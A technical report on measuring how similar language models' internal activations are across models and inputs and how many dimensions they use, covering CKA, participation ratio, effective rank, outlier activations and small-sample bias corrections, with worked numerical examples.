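# Measuring the convergence and dimensionality of representations in language models

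## What convergence and dimensionality mean for a language model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Training, not a programmer, determines what these numbers represent, and two models that write equally good English could in principle arrange them quite differently. Researchers study this arrangement by measuring convergence, which is how similar the activations are across training runs, models or inputs, and dimensionality, which is how many of the thousands of available directions the activations use.

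### From a sentence to a table of numbers

Most current language models are transformers. Before a transformer processes the sentence "The dog chased the cat", a tokeniser splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), in this case five. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the bottom of the stack, the vector at "cat" holds little beyond the word. Some layers up, it can also reflect that a dog is chasing this cat. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

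A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 therefore produces 5 × 32 = 160 activation vectors for this sentence, or about 655,000 numbers. To compare many inputs, a researcher usually picks one layer and keeps a single vector per input. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), which compares language models with brain scans, keeps the vector at the last token. In a model of this kind, the last token's position is the only one that every input token can influence.

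Stacking these vectors gives the activation matrix, which has one row per input (n rows) and one column per coordinate (d columns). The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as this matrix, and this report uses the word only in that sense. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that philosophers also require something to determine that an internal state stands for a dog, rather than for anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. Two models do not meet that requirement just because their activations are similar.

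Real activation matrices are too large to look at, so this example uses one with four inputs and a width of two. Centring means subtracting each column's average, which is 3 for both columns here.

| Input | Activations | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5) | (2, 2) |
| B | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) |
| C | (4, 2) | (1, −1) |
| D | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) |

The covariance matrix describes how much each column varies and how the columns vary together. Its diagonal entries are the average squares of the centred columns, (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 for each. The off-diagonal entry is the average product of the two centred columns, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. If X is the centred activation matrix, the covariance matrix is XᵀX/n. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the same definition. Other papers divide by n − 1, which rescales every entry equally and does not change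 the proportions.

Each column of this layer has a variance of 2.5, but neither column by itself shows that most of the variance lies along the rising diagonal. Inputs A and B are far from the centre along that diagonal, while C and D are close to the centre along the falling one. The variance along a diagonal is the average of the squared projections of the four centred points onto it, which is 4 for the rising diagonal and 1 for the falling one. These two numbers are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the two diagonals are its principal directions. The first principal direction is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to those before it. The full list of eigenvalues is called the variance spectrum. Here the first direction holds 4/5 of the variance.

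The Gram matrix comes from the same table but describes inputs where the covariance matrix describes coordinates. It is XXᵀ, the table of inner products between all pairs of rows (multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up):

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) interprets each entry in this table as the similarity between the network's representations of two inputs. The table's eigenvalues are 16, 4, 0 and 0. Dividing the nonzero ones by four, the number of inputs, gives the covariance eigenvalues, 4 and 1, so the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to that factor.

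The Gram matrix matters because coordinates do not carry over from one model to another. Suppose a second model gives A, B, C and D the centred activations (−2, 2), (2, −2), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every row differs from the first model's, but the second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so its Gram matrix is identical. We should expect separately trained networks to differ in at least this way. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) observes that shuffling the units within a layer, and the outgoing weights to match, gives an equivalent network. There is therefore no reason for coordinate 17 of one model to correspond to coordinate 17 of another. The Gram matrix also has n rows and n columns whatever the layer's width, so it can be used to compare models of different sizes.

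### Three things called convergence

The narrowest sense of convergence concerns networks with the same architecture and training data that differ only in their seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers this way, and the classifiers' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. When they matched each first-layer unit of one network with its most correlated unit in another, the correlations ranged from near 1 to near 0.3. Some features appeared in every network, but some rarer ones had no counterpart in the others. So similar performance does not establish similar representations. But Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone explains the difference.

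Convergence can also be measured across models that differ in architecture, size, training data, or even the type of data. Claims about this kind of convergence are usually about a trend. For example, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that increasingly capable models converge on one shared statistical model of reality. Such a trend wouldn't show that the models are very similar, since similarity can rise steadily and still be low. Models can also be very similar without larger ones being more so.

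Convergence across inputs needs only one model. It means that a network gives different inputs increasingly similar vectors, for instance from one layer to the next. This is stronger than the ordinary closeness between related inputs. *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) gives the example of a vector for "dog" that lies near those for "pet" and "furry" and far from "molasses". A network that converges across inputs may still resemble no other network. The choice of measure also matters. In the small table above, A and B point in exactly the same direction before centring and in opposite directions afterwards, so a researcher who compares directions could report complete agreement or complete opposition from the same four rows.

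"Neural convergence" has no single agreed definition, so researchers who claim it have to state what they compared and which measure they used. Measures differ in which differences between representations they ignore. Klabunde and colleagues list six families of transformation that a measure may be built to disregard, from reordering coordinates to any invertible linear map plus a shift. The result can also depend on which part of the models' processing researchers examine. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems using CKA, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. Representations from before the models' decision scored 0.875, and those from after it scored 0.274. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the reported link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only when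 similarity is measured by neighbour overlap, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common.

"Convergence" has other meanings too. Engineers say that a training run has converged when its loss, the error that training reduces, stops falling, which doesn't show how the model's activations compare with another model's. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) uses the word for homogeneous outputs: language models, including base models that have had no instruction tuning, keep producing the same few images when they write metaphors. This could be true even of models with quite different internal geometry. Closer to the present subject, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared the layers of image networks during training with the same layers at the end of the same run, and found that the lower ones mostly settled first.

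### Width, effective dimension and intrinsic dimension

A layer's dimension can mean its width, its effective dimension or its intrinsic dimension. Picture a wire spring of ten turns in three-dimensional space, where every point on the wire is the activation vector of some input. The width is 3, because each point has three coordinates. The effective dimension is a soft count of the directions that carry most of the variance. If the spring is about as long as it is wide, the variance is nearly equal in all three directions, so the effective dimension is close to 3. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed locally to describe the possibly curved surface on which the activations lie. For the spring it is 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point.

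Stretching the spring until the wire is almost straight leaves the width at 3 and the intrinsic dimension at 1, but the effective dimension drops towards 1 because nearly all the variance now lies along the direction of the stretch. The effective dimension can also fall below the intrinsic dimension. A long, thin ribbon has an intrinsic dimension of 2, since it takes two numbers to locate a point on it, but its effective dimension is close to 1 because almost all the variance runs along its length.

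The architecture fixes a network's width, usually at the same value for every layer of a language model, so the width can't be used to measure the effects of training. The other two quantities depend on the trained weights and the inputs. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that a common formula for effective dimension, the participation ratio, ranges from 1, when all the variance lies on one line, to the full width, when the variance is equal in every direction. Trained networks can fall far below that maximum. Raghu and colleagues kept only 25 well-chosen directions in a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier, and its accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. Matching that accuracy with individual neurons took far more than 25, so the useful directions spanned multiple neurons. For language models, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*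 (2026) describes an intrinsic dimension far below the width.

Older papers may use these terms differently. Raghu and colleagues use "intrinsic dimensionality" for their count of straight directions, which this report calls an effective dimension. *Evidence from fMRI* computes both dimensions and treats them as different properties of the same activations. The effective dimension is the relevant number for someone who wants to compress a layer with a linear map. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the activations vary, even if they lie on a curved surface.

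### Why researchers measure this, and where the measures came from

Interpretability researchers mostly study one model at a time. Suppose one of them finds a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. If other models arrange the same statements similarly, there is good reason to look for a matching direction in them. Otherwise, the finding may apply only to the model studied. A high similarity score between models makes a shared direction more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Kornblith and colleagues note that distances between inputs depend mainly on the largest principal directions, so two models can have a high similarity score and still differ in a direction along which activations vary little.

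The other main use is to see what training changed. Comparing a model's activations on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning shows which layers changed, and the dimension shows whether the activations spread out or collapsed onto fewer directions. Dimension can also mark stages of processing within a trained model. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025) found a stretch of layers with high intrinsic dimension in all five language models they examined, and they connect it with the first full linguistic abstraction of the input.

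The idea of comparing similarities instead of coordinates came from neuroscience. Nobody can match up the cells of two species, or match cells with the units of a computer model, so Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, tabulated how differently each brain or model responds to every pair of stimuli and then compared the tables. A guide from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, measures each difference as 1 minus the correlation of the two response patterns, which gives 0 for perfectly correlated patterns and 2 for opposite ones. In 2015 Li and colleagues asked whether different artificial networks learn similar representations, which they called "convergent learning". SVCCA, introduced in 2017, keeps the directions that hold 99% of each layer's variance, then finds the linear combinations that correlate best between two layers. In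 2019 Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation at least as wide as the number of inputs. To avoid this, they proposed CKA, the normalised overlap of two centred Gram matrices. The experiments in these three papers on artificial networks used mainly image classifiers, so their findings may not hold for language models. Huh and colleagues made language models a main subject of this research in 2024 with the Platonic representation hypothesis. Phillip Isola, the hypothesis's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the field thought the claim obvious and the other half thought it obviously wrong. Gröger and colleagues (2026) have since re-examined it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

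## Choosing inputs, layers and preprocessing

Every measure of convergence or dimension starts from an activation matrix, and researchers have to make several decisions to construct one. The same network can have an effective dimension of 100 or 4 depending on those decisions.

### Which texts, and how many

The choice of texts limits which differences between inputs can show up. A model's representations of a thousand sentences about chemistry will probably vary along fewer directions than its representations of a thousand sentences from the whole web, and the lower number describes the model only on chemistry. Vocabulary also matters. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues found that the size of certain extreme coordinates in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, correlates with how often a token occurred in the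 training data. Two models being compared must receive the same texts in the same order, so that each row of one matrix has a counterpart in the other.

The number of texts limits the dimension that can be measured. The covariance matrix of n texts' representations has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so 500 texts can't give an effective dimension above 499, even in a layer 4,096 wide. Using too few texts can also inflate similarity scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how standard CKA approaches 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. A debiased version corrects this.

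Measures that depend on close neighbours need more inputs than measures of overall arrangement. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of image models, ordinary linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per sample, while a version that gives weight mainly to nearby inputs still varied slightly more with 30,000. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) used a similar number of inputs for language models, 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text. One low-compute check is to recompute the result on half of the texts and see whether it changes.

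### Tokens or whole texts as rows

A matrix can have one row per text or one row per token. Using tokens gives many more rows, such as 100,000 from 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, but the rows are not independent samples. Tokens from one document share a topic and an author. Each token's vector also depends on all the earlier tokens, so the model computes the vectors of two neighbouring tokens late in a document from almost the same input.

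Suppose that any two tokens from the same document have a correlation of ρ in some coordinate. Then m tokens from one document estimate that coordinate's average about as precisely as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tokens would. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 10, so the 100,000 rows are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. Longer documents would barely help, because a document can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 10, independent tokens. Real correlations differ between coordinates and between pairs of tokens, and eigenvalues don't have the same effective n as averages, so this formula isn't suitable as a correction. But it is a reason to take a few tokens from each of many documents, and to resample whole documents when computing error bars. Neighbour overlap needs particular care because two models can score highly just by keeping documents apart, if most of a token's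 nearest neighbours come from its own document.

The dimension measured across the tokens of one text is a different quantity from the dimension measured across many texts with one vector each. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used the tokens of one text as rows and found that the middle layers compress them into a few directions. This is consistent with finding a high dimension in the middle layers across thousands of texts.

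### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

A few entries in a transformer's activation matrix are usually far larger than the rest. An outlier coordinate is a column with extreme values for most tokens, while a massive activation is a single extreme entry, at one token and one coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined outlier coordinates in four older language models, each 768 coordinates wide. They measured how much each coordinate contributed to cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term per coordinate and equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. When they removed the coordinate that contributed most in BERT's layer 11, the recomputed similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. The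 dominant coordinates correlated strongly with position and punctuation, and they were not the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports activations of about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2. It counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B has at most four of these among roughly 40,000 activations. They lie in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting them to zero reduced average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy depends on these values, but they are nearly constant and so carry little information about how inputs differ, which makes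 it reasonable to leave them out of an analysis.

Current models still have both massive activations and outlier coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports massive activations in every model examined so far. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, by Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, found outlier coordinates in the last layer of many modern models, where they push predictions towards frequent words. Changing the architecture may not remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when models of 160 and 290 million parameters were given a protected channel for their answers, training rebuilt the outlier inside that channel. The training method seems to matter more, since *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model of 1.4 billion parameters that was trained with a different optimiser and did not develop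 the usual outliers. It is therefore worth checking each model for outliers before measuring its representations.

A single high-variance direction can greatly reduce the effective dimension as measured by the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 directions that each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 100²/100 = 100. Adding one direction with a variance of 100 lowers it to (100 + 100)²/(100 + 100²) = 40,000/10,100, or about 4, even though the original 100 directions are unchanged and the new one has a standard deviation only ten times theirs.

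A massive activation can do the same through a single row. Suppose a text has a first token whose vector has length 100, followed by 100 tokens with vectors of length 1. The squared lengths are 10,000 for the first token and 100 for all the others together. A theorem by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues implies that one direction then holds at least 10,000/10,100, or 99%, of the total squared length, wherever the other vectors point. They also tested this in LLaMA3 8B by stopping the first layer's feed-forward step from adding to the first token's vector. The entropy of the spectrum, which approaches 0 as one direction dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Much of the compression they measured in the middle layers thus comes from one token.

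### Last token or average

Keeping only the last token's vector usually excludes the first token's massive activation from the matrix, but it makes the result depend on how each text ends. In LLaMA2-7B, a one-sentence text that ends with its first full stop should contribute a row with a massive activation, while a text cut off before the full stop should not. The rows could then differ mainly because of punctuation. Ending every text the same way avoids this.

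Averaging over all tokens is less sensitive to how the text ends, but it includes the first token. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B is about 2,557 on average. If it occurs once, it adds about 51 to its coordinate in the average of a 50-token text, and about 26 in that of a 100-token text. That coordinate then mostly reflects the length of the text, and centring doesn't remove this effect. Researchers can leave out the tokens with massive activations and, preferably, also use texts of equal length.

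Studying single words also involves choosing the contexts in which the model reads them. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of getting a vector for each of 5,000 nouns, including averaging over 50 natural sentences and using a single prompt that asks what the word means. Even an average over many contexts keeps some noise from those particular contexts. To address this, *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the contexts into two halves, estimates an effect separately from each half, and uses the dot product of the two results to estimate the effect's size. This cancels noise that is independent between the halves but keeps whatever they share.

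### Which layer, and which point in it

Layer 0 usually means the vectors from the embedding lookup table, which contain no context, so Schiekiera and colleagues exclude it. In later layers, outliers can make a measure change abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at the output of layer 2 and remain nearly constant until layer 30, so a measure that includes the first token may jump between layers 1 and 2 because of a handful of entries.

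When two models have different numbers of layers, their layers have no natural pairing. A common solution is to compare layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 16 of 32 and layer 20 of 40. Another is to try every pair of layers and keep the best score, which inflates the result unless the chance level is computed with the same search.

Within a layer, the researcher can measure the residual stream or only what one attention or feed-forward step adds to it. The residual stream is a running total, so neighbouring layers share much of their content and tend to look similar. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to a single layer, from which residual connections carry them to all deeper layers. These activations therefore remain in the residual stream but need not appear in what later steps add. The residual stream is better for studying what information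 is available at some depth, while a component's output is better for studying what that component contributes.

### Centring and scaling

Centring removes any offset that all inputs share, such as the mean of 180 in one XLNet coordinate when the others average about −0.08. It does not shrink a coordinate that varies a lot across inputs, and it does little about a single input with an extreme representation.

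Scaling each row to unit length gives every input the same weight, so one very long vector can't dominate the result. But it discards the lengths, which may carry information. The order of scaling and centring also matters. If every vector has the same large offset, scaling before centring leaves the rows almost identical.

Standardising centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity and removed the apparent decline in this agreement in later layers. However, it also gives a coordinate of near-constant noise as much weight as an informative one.

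Standardising also works only on outliers that line up with a coordinate. In the example above, if the direction with variance 100 is a single column, standardising makes all 101 variances equal to 1 and the participation ratio rises to 101. If the same direction is spread evenly over all 101 columns, each column has a variance of about 1.98, so standardising divides every column by the same number and the ratio stays at about 4. Two models that differ only by a rotation can therefore have different dimensions after standardising, so it makes sense to report the dimension with and without standardising.

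### How a few inputs can raise or lower CKA

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied large image classifiers in which long runs of layers had almost identical representations according to CKA. The cause was a small group of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. When one principal direction holds nearly all the variance, CKA reduces to how well the two representations' main directions agree across inputs. CKA was therefore raised between the many layers of a network that the same images dominated, and lowered between the two networks because different images dominated each. Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the effect in all three training runs examined, and in one run removing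 1% was enough.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single point can bring the CKA between a representation and its copy close to zero. As the point moves further away, CKA approaches a limit of roughly √PR/n for a point of typical length, where n is the number of inputs and PR is the participation ratio of the original representation. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, the limit is 10/10,000 = 0.001, although the other 9,999 points are identical. They also retrained an image classifier to raise or lower the CKA between all its layers, while its accuracy went from 85.9% to 85.5% or 85.4%.

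In the test on real image activations, the single point had to move a long way before CKA collapsed, so the result is less worrying for ordinary data. But massive activations in language models are thousands of times larger than typical entries, and here CKA is more likely to be too high than too low. If two models' matrices both include the first token of a text, the same row can dominate both Gram matrices, which puts CKA near 1 even if the models arrange every other token differently.

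Measures that use only the order of distances are less sensitive to outlying points (extreme rows). *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) gives bounds for such measures that depend only on the proportion of outlying points, not on how far away they are. Neighbour overlap also uses only the order of distances, but it is still vulnerable to an outlier coordinate (an extreme column), which changes the distances between all the points.

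### What to report

Someone who wants to reproduce a similarity score or a dimension needs to know:

- the source, number and length of the texts, and how many documents any token-level rows came from;
- the exact model and tokeniser, and whether a start token or a chat prompt preceded each text;
- which tokens supplied each row, how they were averaged, and which ones were left out;
- the layer, how it was chosen, and whether the vectors are from the residual stream or a component, before or after normalisation;
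- the order of centring and scaling, and any coordinates or inputs removed, with the result before and after removal;
- the exact version of the measure, such as standard or debiased CKA, and how the error bars were computed.

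## Estimating dimension from the variance spectrum

An effective dimension reduces a layer's variance spectrum to a single number. Researchers use several formulas, and two of them give values that differ by a factor of 65 on one spectrum described below. Small samples also make the dimension look lower than it is. A reported dimension therefore means little without its formula and the number of inputs.

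### The formulas on one small spectrum

Suppose a layer's eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The participation ratio is then:

PR = (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 64/22 ≈ 2.9

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) notes that adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the participation ratio but raises the rank by one, since the rank counts all nonzero eigenvalues equally. Because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, it mainly reflects the largest ones. If the first eigenvalue in the example doubles to 8, the ratio falls to 144/70, or about 2.1.

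Roy and Vetterli introduced the effective rank in 2007. Dividing each value in the spectrum by the total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy, −Σ p ln p. Like the participation ratio, it equals D when D directions share the variance equally. Some researchers apply it to the eigenvalues and others to the singular values of the centred activation matrix, which are proportional to the eigenvalues' square roots. In the example, the eigenvalue shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an effective rank of about 3.4. The singular values are proportional to 2, 1.41, 1 and 1, which gives about 3.8. Taking square roots reduces the ratio of large values to small ones, so the singular-value version depends much more on the tail of the spectrum. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives Roy and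 Vetterli's definition in terms of singular values.

Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe in 2023 for judging self-supervised image models without labels. It is the singular-value version with a tiny constant added to each share, and it also gives about 3.8 here.

A variance cut-off counts the fewest directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. In the example, the first three directions hold 87.5%, so a 90% cut-off gives four and an 85% cut-off gives three. The count also ignores how evenly the variance is spread among the included directions. Eigenvalues of 2, 2, 2 and 2 also give a count of four at 90%, although their participation ratio is 4, compared with 2.9 in the example.

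The decay exponent describes the shape of the spectrum and isn't a dimension. It is the α in λₖ ≈ c/k^α, where λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue and c is a constant. Researchers estimate it by plotting log λₖ against log k and fitting a straight line, whose slope is −α. For the example, this gives about 1.1. A larger exponent means the variance is more concentrated in the first few directions. The estimate depends on the range of k used for the fit, because the largest eigenvalues may not lie on the line and a small sample distorts the smallest ones. Researchers should therefore report the range with the exponent.

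The table below adds two spectra. One is the example plus 100 eigenvalues of 0.01 each. The other has 4,096 eigenvalues that follow a power law with an exponent of 1 (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on).

| Measure | 4, 2, 1, 1 | With 100 tiny eigenvalues | Power law, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 3.7 | 48 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 3.4 | 7.0 | 431 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 3.8 | 61 | about 3,140 |
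| Directions for 90% of variance | 4 | 14 | about 1,680 |

The 100 tiny directions together hold only 11% of the variance. They barely affect the participation ratio, but they increase the singular-value effective rank sixteenfold. For the power law, a researcher could correctly report that the layer uses 77% of its width or about 1%, depending on the measure. Chun and colleagues cite an earlier finding that if the participation ratio is 48, for example, the 48 largest directions typically explain 70–80% of the variance. In this power law they explain only about half, so the rule can fail when the spectrum has a long tail.

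All of these measures ignore total variance. Eigenvalues of 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 give the same results as 4, 2, 1 and 1, even though the points lie ten times closer together. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) gives an example from a comparison of how varied language models' metaphors were across twelve topics. "Time" was among the least diverse topics by average similarity, but it had nearly the highest effective rank and participation ratio. Most of the responses compared time to a river, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions. Effective dimension therefore shouldn't be used to judge how similar the inputs' vectors are.

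### Why small samples give low estimates

An estimate from n inputs cannot exceed n − 1 dimensions, and it is too low even when n is well above the true dimension.

For the participation ratio, this bias is easy to see in the Gram matrix. The sum of the eigenvalues is proportional to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues is proportional to the sum of all its squared entries. So the participation ratio is the square of the diagonal's sum divided by the sum of all squared entries.

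Suppose a layer's true participation ratio is 100, and that its vectors are already centred and all have length 1. Two different inputs then have an average squared inner product of 1/100. With 100 inputs:

- The numerator is 100² = 10,000.
- The 9,900 entries for pairs of different inputs contribute about 99 to the denominator.
- The 100 diagonal entries, which pair each input with itself, contribute another 100.

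The estimate is 10,000/199, or about 50, which is half the true value. The error comes from the diagonal. An input always has a large inner product with itself, and in a small sample these self-pairs are a large share of all pairs. In general, for vectors of equal length,

1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/true value.

For a true value of 100, the estimate climbs with n like this:

| Inputs (n) | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
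|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 20 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 80 | 91 | 99 |

Brain recordings add a second source of bias, because an experiment records only some of an area's neurons. Chun and colleagues show that the estimate then follows

1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/q + 1/true value,

where q is the number of recorded units. This assumes that n, q and the true value are all large, and that the inputs produce responses of similar overall strength, as do the units. With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true value of 50, the formula gives an estimate of about 29. If some inputs produce much longer vectors than others, the 1/n term gets larger, as if the sample were smaller. A few texts with extreme activations can therefore worsen the bias as well as distort the spectrum directly.

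### Correcting the participation ratio

The correction by Chun and colleagues leaves out the pairs that match an input with itself. In the example with 100 inputs, there are 9,900 pairs of different inputs. Their squared inner products average 1/100, and the products of their squared lengths average 1. Dividing the second average by the first gives 100, the true dimension. The correction treats units the same way. Expanding a squared inner product gives a term for every pair of units, including each unit paired with itself, and the correction keeps only the terms that involve two different units.

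Centring makes this harder because the average it subtracts contains every input, including the two being compared, which brings self-pairs back in. The corrected estimate therefore expresses the centred formula as a combination of averages that involve two, three or four inputs, and computes each average only over distinct inputs, so it needs at least four. To avoid looping over every combination, it sums over all of them with matrix operations and subtracts the cases where inputs coincide. The amount of computation then grows with the size of the matrix in the same way as for the ordinary estimate.

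The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't generally give an unbiased result.

Researchers can apply the correction to inputs only, to units only, or to both. For a language model, I expect the inputs-only version to be right in most cases, since every unit is available.

 

Correcting for the finite number of units as well treats the layer as a sample from an infinitely wide one. For a layer of width 4,096 with a participation ratio of 1,000, this would raise the estimate to about 1,320, which no longer describes the layer itself.

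Chun and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with a true dimension of 50. They varied the number of inputs with 100 units, then the number of units with 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 except for a slight bias in very small samples. They then drew between 50 and 500 random subsamples from each of four sets of brain responses to natural images, recorded in mouse visual cortex, two areas of macaque visual cortex and human visual cortex. The fully corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as the number of images or units changed, while the uncorrected one depended on both. This is evidence that the corrected estimate is stable, but only the synthetic test shows directly that it is accurate, because the true dimension of these brain areas is unknown.

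For language models, they used last-token vectors from a Llama 3 base model of width 4,096, run on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting only for inputs worked as well as the full correction, while correcting only for units did as badly as no correction. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimate was far too low but kept its overall shape across layers. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers.

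The method assumes that the rows are independent, but tokens from the same document are correlated, so leaving out only the self-pairs would probably still underestimate the dimension. A natural extension is to leave out every pair of tokens from the same document.

### Plotting the estimate against n

A researcher can detect this bias by computing the dimension on random subsets of the texts, such as an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of them, and plotting the average dimension at each size against n. If the curve is still rising at the full sample, the last value is best reported as a lower bound. If each row is a token, the subsets should consist of whole documents. Otherwise the curve can flatten because the added tokens come from the same few documents, even though new documents would raise it again.

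For the participation ratio, plotting 1/estimate against 1/n also helps. By the formula above, the points should lie near a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/(true value). Two sample sizes are enough for a rough answer. If the estimate is 67 with 200 texts and 80 with 400, then 2/80 − 1/67 is about 0.01, which suggests a true value near 100. The effective rank has no equally simple correction, because its logarithms can't be written as averages over pairs of inputs. The practical solution is to increase n until the estimate levels off.

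*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) ran a check of this kind on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured the participation ratio of last-prompt-token vectors for 200 benchmark questions under different prompts, then repeated the measurement with 25, 50, 100 and 150 questions. The qualitative differences between prompts were stable, but that doesn't imply the values were accurate. If two prompts had true dimensions of 50 and 100, the formula would give about 40 and 67 with 200 questions, and about 17 and 20 with 25. The order is right at both sizes, but most of the difference is lost with 25 questions.

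*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) reports that the effective rank of feed-forward activations, divided by their width, is lower in larger models. Using the same number of inputs, n, for every model could produce this trend by itself, because the ceiling of n − 1 on the rank is a smaller fraction of a wider layer. A comparison across widths can rule this out only if n is large compared with the width of the widest layer.

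### Measured values in language models

Wang and colleagues used the largest samples here, with 10 million token vectors for each type of activation. They found that attention outputs, which the attention step adds to the residual stream, have an effective rank of around 60% of the width, compared with around 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. They calculated effective rank from singular values and excluded vectors with extreme lengths. The table gives their results for the middle layers of several models, with percentages of the width in brackets.

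| Model and text (10 million vectors each) | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |

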